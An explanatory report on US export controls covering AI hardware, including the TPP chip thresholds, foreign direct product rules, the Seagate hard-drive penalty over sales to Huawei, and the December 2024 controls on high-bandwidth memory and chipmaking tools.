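# Export controls on AI supply chains and on computing hosted in third countries

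## What export controls cover and how they reach abroad

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to certain foreign places, people or uses. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products, such as precision machine tools, that also have a military use. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to hardware used for artificial intelligence, mostly aiming at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

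The early AI controls covered one product, the advanced processor, and mainly applied to shipments from the factory to buyers in China. But a processor needs other equipment to work, and people can use it remotely. Most of the later changes to the rules stem from these two facts.

### Inside an AI data centre

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, where thousands of processors may work on a single job. The main parts come from fairly few suppliers.

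| Part | What it does | Typical suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | The arithmetic of training and running a model | Nvidia and AMD (United States) design them; TSMC (Taiwan) makes most of them |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacked memory beside the processor that feeds it data fast enough | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Storage | Hard drives and flash drives for training data and saved copies of models | Seagate and Western Digital (United States) and Toshiba (Japan) for hard drives; Samsung and others for flash |
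| Networking | Switches, cables and optical links that let many processors act as one machine | Nvidia, Broadcom and Arista (United States); Chinese companies make many of the optical parts |
| Power and cooling | Transformers, backup supply, heat removal | Schneider Electric (France), Siemens (Germany), Vertiv (United States) |

American companies design the processor, the most valuable part of an AI server, but little of the manufacturing happens in the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, a 2022 processor and the example used here, in Taiwan and packages it with Korean memory. A Taiwanese company often builds the server. Controls that covered only exports from the United States would miss most of this trade.

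### Exports, reexports and transfers

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the goods do not move. For example, sending a server from California to Singapore is an export, and sending it on to Malaysia is a reexport. If the Malaysian owner then sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Goods that pass through Singapore on their way to China count as goods sent to China.

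Sharing knowledge can also count as an export. Someone in the United States who shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national has made a "deemed export" to that person's country.

These controls apply only to items "subject to the EAR", the phrase that defines BIS's jurisdiction. It covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Most ordinary products that are subject to the EAR still need no licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are classed as EAR99, and they can usually be exported without a licence unless the destination, recipient or use is restricted.

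### Four questions about one shipment

An exporter who follows BIS's *Part 732*, the EAR's guide for users, starts by asking what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. The answer to any one of these questions can create a licence requirement. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer is ready to ship servers that each contain eight H100s.

The servers are classified under the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of products with a code for each entry. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. A single chip over the limit makes the whole computer controlled.

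BIS sets that limit mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts one such step (D = A × B + C) as two operations, as BIS (2023) explained in a note to a neighbouring entry on the list. The chip's data sheet may therefore already give twice the MacTOPS, in which case that figure only needs to be multiplied by the number of bits.

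Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the version of the H100 built for large servers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. TPP excludes this shortcut, which halves the figure to about 989. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different number format. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A lower threshold applies to chips with high performance for their area; without it, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from several smaller chips.

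On a licence application, the exporter adds up the total processing performance of the chips in each item, according to the copy of the EAR on CustomsMobile, a trade-reference site. For one eight-chip server, the sum is about 127,000.

TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, which matters a lot for running models. Nvidia's H20, designed for Chinese customers after the threshold changed in 2023, has a TPP of only about 2,400 but has more high-bandwidth memory than the original H100.

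The next check is the destination. If the pallet is going to Shenzhen, the manufacturer needs a licence because China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The chip rules always list Macau alongside this group. The 2023 rules also require a licence for other destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Malaysia was not among them, so sending the pallet to Kuala Lumpur would not by itself have required a licence.

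A shipment might still need a licence because of who receives it. BIS treats a company according to where it, or its ultimate parent, has its head office, a rule this report calls the headquarters test. If the Kuala Lumpur buyer is a subsidiary of a Beijing company, the manufacturer needs a licence just as it would for a shipment to Beijing. BIS repeated this rule in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). BIS had spent the previous year declining to enforce some newer chip rules, and exporters might have thought this one had lapsed too. The recipient may also be named on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

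The planned use of a server can be enough to require a licence. If a manufacturer knows that its servers will end up in a supercomputer in China, it needs a licence even if the buyer has no Chinese parent and appears on no list. These end-use controls can also apply to weaker servers whose chips fall below the TPP threshold.

BIS rules can also bar a deal with a buyer who supports a weapons-proliferation project through financing, contracting or freight forwarding, even if the purchase itself looks harmless.

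### Goods made abroad

The servers in the example are Taiwanese products. Two rules bring such goods under US law, one based on what a product contains and the other on how its maker produced it.

The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR if controlled US parts make up no more than a set share of its value. The share is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. A Japanese machine worth $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled US parts is therefore exempt if it is shipped to China but subject to the EAR if it is shipped to Iran. The exporter calculates the share. BIS has abolished the exemption for some products, so any amount of the relevant US content makes them subject to the EAR. Certain chipmaking tools, for example, are subject to the EAR when shipped to China if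 they contain a single US-origin chip.

A product that passes this test can still fall under a foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad using US technology, software or equipment. Such a rule can apply because the product is the direct result of listed US technology or software, such as chip-design programs, or because it comes from a factory where an essential piece of equipment is itself the product of US technology. BIS counts testing equipment as essential, so one tester at the end of a production line could be enough. Almost all advanced chip factories rely on American tools somewhere, so the H100 is subject to US law when it leaves a factory in Taiwan, even if it contains no American parts.

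A test this broad would cover a large share of the world's electronics if nothing else limited it. Most of the rules therefore apply only to particular destinations, recipients or uses. *Part 734* contained eleven foreign direct product rules in April 2026. One covers items for supercomputers in China, another covers chipmaking tools bound for countries under arms embargoes, and others apply to Russia, to Iran and to companies with a special mark on the Entity List. The rules for advanced computing chips and for AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) apply to all destinations but cover only a short list of products.

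Enforcement abroad depends on more than the text of the rules. US officials can inspect goods abroad, but their own rules require them to respect the host nation's laws as far as possible, and they have to work with governments that may not share their aims. A foreign company that complies with the EAR still has to obey the law of its own country, even where the two conflict. The rules have force largely because a company like TSMC cannot do without American tools and customers, while a small trading firm in a third country has much less to lose by breaking them.

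### What the seller has to know

The end-use controls and most of the foreign direct product rules apply only where someone has "knowledge" of where the goods are going or what they are for. BIS defines knowledge broadly to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. "Reason to know" has the same meaning as "knowledge".

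Suppose the buyer in Kuala Lumpur was set up two months ago, has no building with enough electricity for the servers, and wants to pay through a company in Hong Kong. These are the sort of "red flags" that suggest diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a place or user other than the one authorised, though they don't prove it. BIS lets a seller rely on what the customer says, with no general duty to check it, unless there are red flags, in which case the seller has to ask about the real user, use and destination. If the answers don't explain the red flags and the seller ships anyway, BIS may treat that as knowledge of a violation. Keeping such information from management doesn't protect a firm, which may be guilty of "self-blinding" under BIS's *Know your customer guidance* if it has no procedures for bringing the information to senior officials.

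BIS has lately relied more on the wider definition of knowledge. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, cites the $140 million resolution that the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to with BIS and the Justice Department in July 2025 over exports to China. The BIS part rested on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, rather than on actual knowledge alone. Carlson reads this as an escalation, which seems right, though the settlement doesn't establish how a court would decide what probability is high enough. The knowledge standard also leaves much of the investigation to the seller, which earns money from the sale and may see no red flag if the customer has a plausible story and clean paperwork.

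### The rules of 2022 and 2023, and the dispute over them

In October 2022 BIS put licence requirements on advanced AI chips bound for China, on computers containing them, on items for Chinese supercomputers and on some chipmaking equipment. It also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced chip factories there. A year later it revised the chip threshold and extended the controls to more countries. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) counted 22 arms-embargo countries, plus Macau, for which BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, meaning that it expects to refuse unless the applicant can show a good reason. The same revision introduced the headquarters test to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign branches. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since replaced the presumption of denial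 with case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China and Macau, though these exports still need a licence.

The official justification for the controls is military. BIS argued in 2023 that advanced chips and supercomputers help in developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of these systems. It also argued that China wants the hardware to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The same server can train a translation model or help design a missile, and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at it, so BIS restricts the chips for everyone in China instead of trying to identify the military users.

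Opponents reply that American companies lose sales, and with them money for research, while competitors fill the gap. A member of Congress passed on a warning from a constituent who expected foreign products, including Chinese ones, to replace American goods. Other comments BIS received on the 2022 rule were about its complexity. One said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse legal business to be safe. Another put the number of affected products and components in the tens of millions. BIS denied that the rules were that hard to understand, though it simplified the chip threshold. It also said it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone.

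BIS did, however, refuse companies' request for more time before such rules take effect. It answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That reasoning depends on China being unable to find the same things elsewhere soon, while the warning about substitutes depends on China finding them eventually. Both may be true, in which case the controls hold China back for a time but leave it with a stronger industry later. How long they would hold it back is hard to estimate.

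Rules about foreign-made goods also strain alliances, because they restrict whom companies in friendly countries may sell to. BIS has made some allowance for this. It removed the de minimis exemption for one class of lithography machine, the tool that prints circuit patterns on silicon, when the machine will be used to make advanced chips, but the exemption still applies if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. An ally can therefore avoid some American rules by adopting similar ones, though this does not leave it entirely free to decide.

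The controls have since spread to other parts of the data centre and the tools that make them. BIS penalised Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei, and began controlling high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The 2022 threshold included the speed of the connections between chips, but BIS dropped that criterion a year later.

The controls have also expanded towards remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who never takes possession of them. When an engineer in Shanghai rents servers in Malaysia, the chips are shipped to Malaysia and stay there, and only data crosses the border. The headquarters test applies to a Chinese company that buys chips abroad, but it did not stop the same company from renting them from a Malaysian owner. For three years, until its rule of November 2026, BIS had no general licence requirement for such rentals.

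## Hard drives for Huawei: the Seagate penalty

Most hard drives and flash drives in data centres need no US export licence. Yet in April 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling ordinary hard drives to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, servers and AI processors. In June 2026 this was still BIS's largest civil penalty outside a criminal case, according to Reuters' *Seagate reaches $175 million settlement of shareholder claims* (2026).

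The sales took place in 2020 and 2021, before the AI chip rules existed, and BIS did not accuse anyone of using the drives for AI. The case is about how a government can cut one company off from a product that almost everyone else may buy.

### How a drive made in Asia came under US law

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. As the law firm Husch Blackwell explains, the listing generally covered goods made and shipped outside the United States only if their share of controlled US content exceeded the de minimis threshold. Seagate had factories in the United States, China, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Northern Ireland, so it could keep selling Huawei drives from Thailand, for example, without a licence if they stayed below that threshold.

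BIS closed this gap on 17 August 2020 with a foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei and its listed affiliates, which carry a special mark ("footnote 1") on the Entity List. BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC* applies the rule to the drives in these steps:

1. A listed Huawei company was the buyer, and Seagate knew it.
2. Seagate's plants used a laser-based machine, made by another company, that scans disks for tiny pits, bumps and particles.
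3. That machine was the direct product of US technology with the code 3E991, which covers know-how for fairly ordinary electronics and test equipment. The code is one of those named in the rule.
4. BIS regards such equipment as essential if it is involved in any stage of production, and treats essential equipment as a "major component" of the plant.
5. The drives therefore came from a plant with a major component derived from listed US technology. That made them subject to the EAR, and Seagate needed a licence to sell them to Huawei.

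Seagate had no licence. BIS reached the same conclusion based on a second supplier's machines, which etched and coated the parts that read and write data.

None of these steps depends on what is inside the drive. The export lawyer Sussman (2024) points out in *Seagate's $300M Lesson* that even the scanner's own code, 3B992, is not among the codes in the rule. US law applies because of the technology used to make the scanner. If Seagate had made an identical drive using only equipment made without such technology, it could have sold that drive to Huawei freely.

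Minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee investigated the sales in 2021 and also concluded that they were probably illegal, but on the grounds that the drives contained semiconductors covered by the rule. BIS's case did not depend on that argument.

### Why Seagate thought it could sell

According to BIS, Seagate read the rule as applying only to the last stage of manufacturing. On that reading, a machine that inspects disks or etches parts early in the process would not count. On 14 September 2020, the company's chief financial officer told an investor conference that the assessment was still under way, but added, "I don't see any particular restriction for us".

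The law firm Simpson Thacher has some sympathy for companies in this position, describing the foreign direct product rules as complex and vague. It says they give no clear guidance on when something is a "direct product" and leave doubt about what counts as a "major component". The Senate staff's different legal theory suggests that this complaint is fair. But the complaint is a weaker defence of Seagate's particular reading, because the August 2020 notice that published the rule already said that equipment used in any production stage was essential.

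Seagate also had warnings. Its only two competitors, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped selling to Huawei, and both said they would need BIS's permission to resume. On 27 January 2021 the supplier of the etching and coating machines notified Seagate that the machines derived from 3E991 technology. The supplier explained that using them in manufacture, inspection or even quality assurance could trigger the licence requirement for Huawei, but Seagate kept shipping drives to Huawei for another eight months.

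Seagate could have applied for a licence, but its representatives told the Senate staff that it had not. Sussman writes that BIS was not granting such licences. If Seagate expected a refusal, it had a reason not to apply, because an application might well have ended the trade.

Seagate maintained in October 2022 that its drives were not subject to the regulations, Reuters reported. It settled the following April and admitted the conduct BIS had described, though the legal news site JD Supra quotes the company as saying it had believed it was complying. In the settlement, Seagate also waived its right to a hearing and to court review, so no judge ruled on whose reading of the regulations was correct.

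One issue in a shareholder lawsuit over the same sales was whether a seller with "reasons for concern" has to ask BIS for guidance. Seagate argued that BIS's know-your-customer guidance dealt with unknown end users, whereas Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei. In August 2025 the judge declined to send the issue to an appeals court before trial. According to a case summary by Midpage (2025), she thought the guidance could require a seller to inquire even without actual knowledge of a violation. The parties then settled, so other companies have no appellate ruling from the case to rely on.

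### A year as the only supplier

Only three companies could make the drives Huawei needed, and by mid-September 2020 two had stopped supplying it, leaving Seagate as its only supplier. In December, Seagate and Huawei signed a three-year agreement that named Seagate as Huawei's "strategic supplier" and gave it priority over other suppliers. According to a Huawei message that reached Seagate's senior managers, hard-drive revenue rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to $600 million in 2020.

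The Senate staff cite a Deutsche Bank estimate that Seagate's share of the world hard-drive market rose by five percentage points in the last quarter of 2020, to 51 per cent. The bank attributed the rise to the sales to Huawei.

Demand was so strong that Seagate diverted drives from other customers. When a colleague was disappointed by the volume going to an American buyer, one senior manager explained that the company had "moved supply to support China". Between January and September 2021, Seagate also approved over $1 billion in temporary credit lines so that Huawei could buy more drives, including one for $350 million that it approved within minutes. In a further agreement signed in March 2021, Huawei agreed to buy at least 5.2 million drives that year.

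Seagate supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives for $1.1 billion, or roughly $150 each, before the sales stopped on 29 September 2021. BIS counted 429 violations, an average of about 17,000 drives per violation.

The competitors' restraint thus made it more profitable to keep selling. This is a general weakness of controls on a single buyer, because each supplier that obeys leaves more business for one that does not. It also gives the suppliers that obey a strong motive to report one that does not. BIS encouraged such reports the day before it announced the penalty, with a policy of giving companies credit in any future case against them if their tips about others led to enforcement. The trade journal Export Compliance Manager (2023) notes that the policy covers tips about competitors, and that the published documents do not reveal how BIS learned of Seagate's sales. There was little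 to uncover, since the company had announced its intentions at a conference.

### Was the penalty large enough?

BIS (2023) estimates that the $300 million penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. Sussman puts the maximum penalty at about $2.2 billion.

Seagate is paying in twenty quarterly instalments of $15 million, the last due in July 2028. It must also complete three audits of its compliance with the foreign direct product rules, the first by an outside consultant. BIS also imposed a five-year ban on taking part in exports subject to the EAR, but suspended it on condition that Seagate pays and delivers the audits on time. The ban would probably harm Seagate far more than the fine, because the company makes drives in several countries and ships them worldwide.

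Shareholders also sued Seagate, accusing it of inflating its share price by concealing the illegal sales. The company settled for $175 million while denying wrongdoing. A court gave final approval after a hearing on 17 November 2026, according to *In re Seagate Technology Holdings plc Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' law firm, BLB&G. Reuters reported that Seagate had set aside $105 million and expected insurers to pay the rest. Together with the fine, this brings Seagate's own cost to about $405 million, well above BIS's estimate of the profit.

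The punishment looks substantial as a deterrent, but it did much less to keep drives from Huawei. BIS sent its proposed charges in August 2022, eleven months after the last sale, and imposed the penalty in April 2023. The Senate staff complained in October 2021 that BIS had neither clarified the rule nor punished anyone for breaking it, and that this encouraged companies to continue. BIS officials had told them that such investigations could take up to five years. A concealed sale is unlikely to be resolved faster than this open one by a well-known company.

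### A control that follows the customer

Sussman classes standard hard drives as EAR99, the category for goods that usually need no licence. The Huawei rule restricts sales to a particular buyer without changing that classification, so drives from the same production line in Thailand can be off limits to Huawei but freely available to another Chinese company. In January 2024 Sussman counted about 800 Chinese organisations on the Entity List without a mark like Huawei's. The Huawei rule does not cover sales to them, although sales to them would still need a licence for many goods subject to the EAR for other reasons, including American-made drives.

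This spares ordinary trade, but Huawei could try to avoid the restriction by having someone else buy the goods. BIS anticipated this, and its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applies the restriction if a marked company is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user, or if the goods will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders. BIS also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list, many of them branches of its cloud business, because it believed that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the controls.

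Selling through a reseller therefore does not legally protect a manufacturer that knows the drives are going to Huawei. But if the reseller hides the real customer, the manufacturer may lack the knowledge that triggers the rule, unless red flags should have alerted it. The Senate staff said they had received evidence that Seagate might resume supplies through a restructured server subsidiary of Huawei. BIS brought no such charge, and the allegation remains unproven.

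Huawei's agreement was for 5.2 million drives a year, or more than 14,000 a day, which a small trading company could not easily pass off as its own needs. A data centre needs far fewer. A hundred petabytes, far more than the text used to train a language model, would fit on 5,000 drives of 20 terabytes each, leaving aside spare copies. That is about a third of one day's supply under the agreement. A control on a named buyer can disrupt a manufacturer that puts drives into millions of products, but it is unlikely to leave a determined AI developer without storage.

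### Hard drives and flash in 2026

The US appears to have no general export control on storage for AI data centres, either in force or formally proposed. The AI chip rules cover processors, the computers that contain them and high-bandwidth memory, but not storage. A hard drive or flash drive sold separately is not controlled merely because a buyer will use it to train a model.

Storage can still come under narrower rules. A drive built into a server with controlled AI chips needs the same licence as the server. Drives subject to the EAR also need a licence if the seller knows that they are for a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer by its computing power within a given space, so a large AI cluster can qualify. Sales to Huawei remain restricted. The United States also limits the tools that Chinese factories can buy to make advanced flash memory.

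BIS identified only three capable manufacturers of hard drives in 2020, so the usual objection to broader BIS controls on storage, that too many companies make it, is wrong for hard drives. Losing two of the three suppliers affected Huawei quickly. In January 2021, Seagate's staff warned that one of Huawei's production lines might stop if a batch of drives failed to arrive. If all three had refused to sell, Huawei could not simply have turned to a Chinese maker of hard drives.

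Huawei could have turned to flash memory. Companies in South Korea, Japan, the United States and China make it, and YMTC gives Chinese buyers a domestic supplier, which they lack for hard drives. Flash usually costs more for the same capacity, so switching a large archive would be expensive, but an AI developer already paying for thousands of processors could probably afford it. American controls on YMTC's equipment may limit how much it can produce or how good its products become, but they do not stop it from supplying flash.

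The stronger objection to a general control is that banks, hospitals and operators of security cameras use the same drives as AI companies. BIS has no measure like TPP for identifying the drives that matter for AI, and capacity would be a poor substitute because a buyer can replace a few large drives with more small ones. BIS would have to review sales of millions of ordinary drives to slightly hinder a few AI developers, who need comparatively few drives and could buy them almost anywhere.

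## Memory and chipmaking tools: the December 2024 rule

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a much better target for AI export controls than hard drives. Only three large companies supply it, ordinary memory is far slower for its size, and almost every advanced chip for AI data centres uses it, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). That rule, issued in December 2024, restricted sales of HBM to China. It also extended US control over foreign-made tools, including some that a Chinese company would need to make HBM itself.

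### Why a processor waits for its memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. A single H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights, which limits it to roughly 48 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic for each token, about 140 billion operations, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processor spends over 99 per cent of its time waiting for data from memory.

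Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user. But the chip must also store a record of every conversation, and these records fill the memory. Faster arithmetic solves neither problem, which is why Nvidia's H20 was attractive for running models despite its low TPP.

Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. In the generation that the H100 uses, each stack has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on an ordinary server memory module.

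### How the rule measures HBM

BIS controls HBM by its "memory bandwidth density":

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A memory stack needs a licence for China if its bandwidth density (gigabytes per second per square millimetre) is greater than 2. An HBM3 stack with 1,024 data lines, each carrying 6.4 gigabits per second, has a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second (1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8). If it covers 110 square millimetres, its density is about 7.4, well over the limit. An ordinary memory chip of the same size that delivers 13 gigabytes per second has a density of about 0.1.

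The rule limits memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth divided by area. This is harder to avoid than a limit on bandwidth alone, which a manufacturer could have met by making smaller, slower stacks and putting more of them around each processor at little extra cost. Halving both a stack's bandwidth and its area leaves its density unchanged. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, and it applied the rule to any memory above the threshold, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard.

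BIS made an exception for slower HBM, with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An older HBM2 stack that delivers 256 gigabytes per second from 92 square millimetres, for example, has a density of about 2.8. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip, and ship straight to the factory that will package it. The finished chip must normally stay below the processor thresholds. If the packaging company is not from the United States or a friendly country, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. A discrepancy of more than 1 per cent is a red flag, which the seller must resolve or report to BIS within 60 days.

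### Memory inside a finished processor

The HBM control covers stacks sold on their own. Once a manufacturer packages a stack with a processor, BIS treats the combination as a processor and judges it by its TPP and its performance per unit of area. A stack attached only to a chip that controls it still counts as HBM.

This makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from building their own AI processors, which BIS said relied on imported HBM. But it also meant that China could import a lot of fast memory in processors below the computing thresholds. Nvidia's H20 was one such chip until April 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export it. BIS's move in 2026 to case-by-case review for some processors has a similar effect, because each processor it approves includes HBM.

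### Stacks made in South Korea

SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM in South Korea. Their factories use American technology, so their products are subject to US law under the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A Korean company therefore needs a US licence to send HBM to a customer in China. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial if the customer is Chinese, or a presumption of approval if it belongs to a company based elsewhere, such as an American chip designer.

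The headquarters test applies too, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery in Malaysia. In other respects, the HBM control is narrower than the one on processors. Destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement for a shipment to a Vietnamese company in Vietnam, and BIS left HBM out of its November 2026 remote access rule.

The rule has an allied exemption for chipmaking tools but not for memory, so South Korea cannot remove its companies from the HBM control by adopting an equivalent one.

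### Tools built outside the United States

By 2024, American toolmakers already faced restrictions on sales to advanced Chinese chip factories, but BIS found that the Chinese companies it was worried about kept buying tools made elsewhere. It responded with two new foreign direct product rules. One covers the most sensitive tools going to any buyer in China. The other covers a wider range of tools going to companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List, a new label for companies that BIS links to advanced chip production.

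Both rules reach further than the one BIS used against Seagate, which depended on US-derived machines in the company's own factories. Under the 2024 rules, a tool is covered even if the toolmaker's factory has no such machines, as long as the tool contains a chip from a factory that does. BIS presumes that almost any chip meets this condition, because American tools are common in chip factories. A single chip on a tool's control board is therefore a red flag that the seller has to resolve.

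BIS also removed the de minimis exemption for these tools if they contain a US-origin chip on its control list, so a $10 chip can be enough to bring a $5 million machine under US export controls. Together, the two changes cover tools with American chips and tools with foreign chips made on American equipment, so very few modern machines fall outside them.

Some of the tools BIS added matter specifically for HBM, including machines that etch the deep, narrow holes for a stack's vertical wires and machines that thin the back of a wafer to expose those wires. BIS also changed its definition of advanced memory. The old definition depended on the width of a chip's features, so a factory could pack in more memory by stacking chips without meeting that definition. The new one accounts for the density of the whole stack, which brings a factory making HBM under the end-use controls for advanced chip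 production.

### What the exemption offers an ally

The foreign-tool rules largely exempt exporters in 33 countries listed by BIS, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list. A country outside the list can earn an exemption for the most sensitive tools if it puts the same tools on its own control list and reviews licences under the same policy as the United States.

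For one of the most sensitive tools, with a foreign-made chip inside, the new rule works out as follows:

| Exporter to China | Does the new rule require a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | No; Japanese law decides |
| Chinese-owned company in Japan | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Japanese company | Yes, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls |
| Korean company in South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |

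The 33 exempt countries do not have to show that their controls are equivalent to American ones, although people often describe the exemption that way. BIS reasoned that their governments belong to multilateral export-control agreements and have the authority to control the important tools. So the Dutch government can let ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, sell a particular machine to China even if BIS would have refused. But the exemption covers only the new rules, so a Dutch machine with more than 25 per cent controlled American content is still subject to the EAR.

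The arrangement avoids a direct conflict with allies but leaves some gaps. A country's controls count as equivalent if it lists the same items and reviews licences in the same way, even if it does not restrict repairs or the supply of ordinary spare parts. Chip factories need both constantly, and with them a Chinese factory that can no longer buy a new machine may get years of additional use from one it already has.

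BIS tried to limit this where it has jurisdiction. It warned sellers to look into requests to service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work, and it began controlling products that make certain older lithography machines more productive. It also clarified that a software key needs a licence whenever the software or hardware it unlocks would need one, even if the customer has used the product for years. But an engineer from an exempt country who services a machine outside US jurisdiction is mostly subject to his own government's rules.

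Tools already in China are even harder to control. If a seller delivered a machine to a Chinese warehouse before the rule, the buyer needs no new licence to move it to the factory it was originally intended for, because BIS does not count the move as an in-country transfer. A company that bought early can keep installing machines long after sales stop.

### Yearly licences for the Korean plants in China

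Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. For several years, both companies could bring American tools into these plants without individual licences, under an open-ended permission called "validated end-user" status. The US government withdrew this status in 2025. Since 2026 the companies have needed a licence for each year, and on 9 December 2026 they still had none for 2027, according to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박* (Kwon, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24.

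A year is a short time to plan a chip factory. An expert Kwon interviewed said the plants do not make the most advanced products, but they produce large volumes and need regular upgrades to keep costs down. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are spending more on equipment for their Chinese flash plants through 2027, even as access to Western tools becomes less predictable. They may be buying while they still can, though strong demand for memory would also explain the spending.

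Delays under a control meant to limit chipmaking in China may also have lost the United States two factories. SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm wanted to expand the Dalian plant and use the proceeds to help pay for two flash factories in New York State, a $45 billion project. By November, the US government had held back approval for the American tools that Dalian needed, according to *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026). On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. The company says it has no finalised plans and is considering various options.

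### What China had by late 2026

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of export controls. Sellers had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the rule, and shipments already on their way in early January 2025 had until 3 February to arrive.

It is hard to tell how much of this stock remains. Downing (2026) notes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei now ships its own HBM without a named source. The memory could come from a Chinese factory, old stock or diversion, and each would imply something different about how well the control works.

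The clearest evidence on Chinese production concerns ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading DRAM maker. By the end of August 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October it sent samples to two Chinese designers of AI processors, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) puts the yield, the share of output that works, at 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

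CXMT reportedly decided to start production anyway. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. In late November 2026, Downing wrote that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

The effect on tool imports is less clear. Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT is trying to expand while facing restrictions on essential imported equipment. This suggests the tool controls are having some effect, but it doesn't show how much of CXMT's low HBM3E yield comes from missing tools and how much from inexperience. New producers of HBM usually struggle at first, even with the best equipment.

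### Is memory now the limit on Chinese AI chips?

There is a good case that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's production of AI processors. Chinese companies can design these processors and have some of them made in China, but each needs several stacks of HBM, which no Chinese factory can yet supply in volume. The Information describes memory as a key constraint on these processors. CXMT's decision to start production at low yields also suggests that customers badly need HBM.

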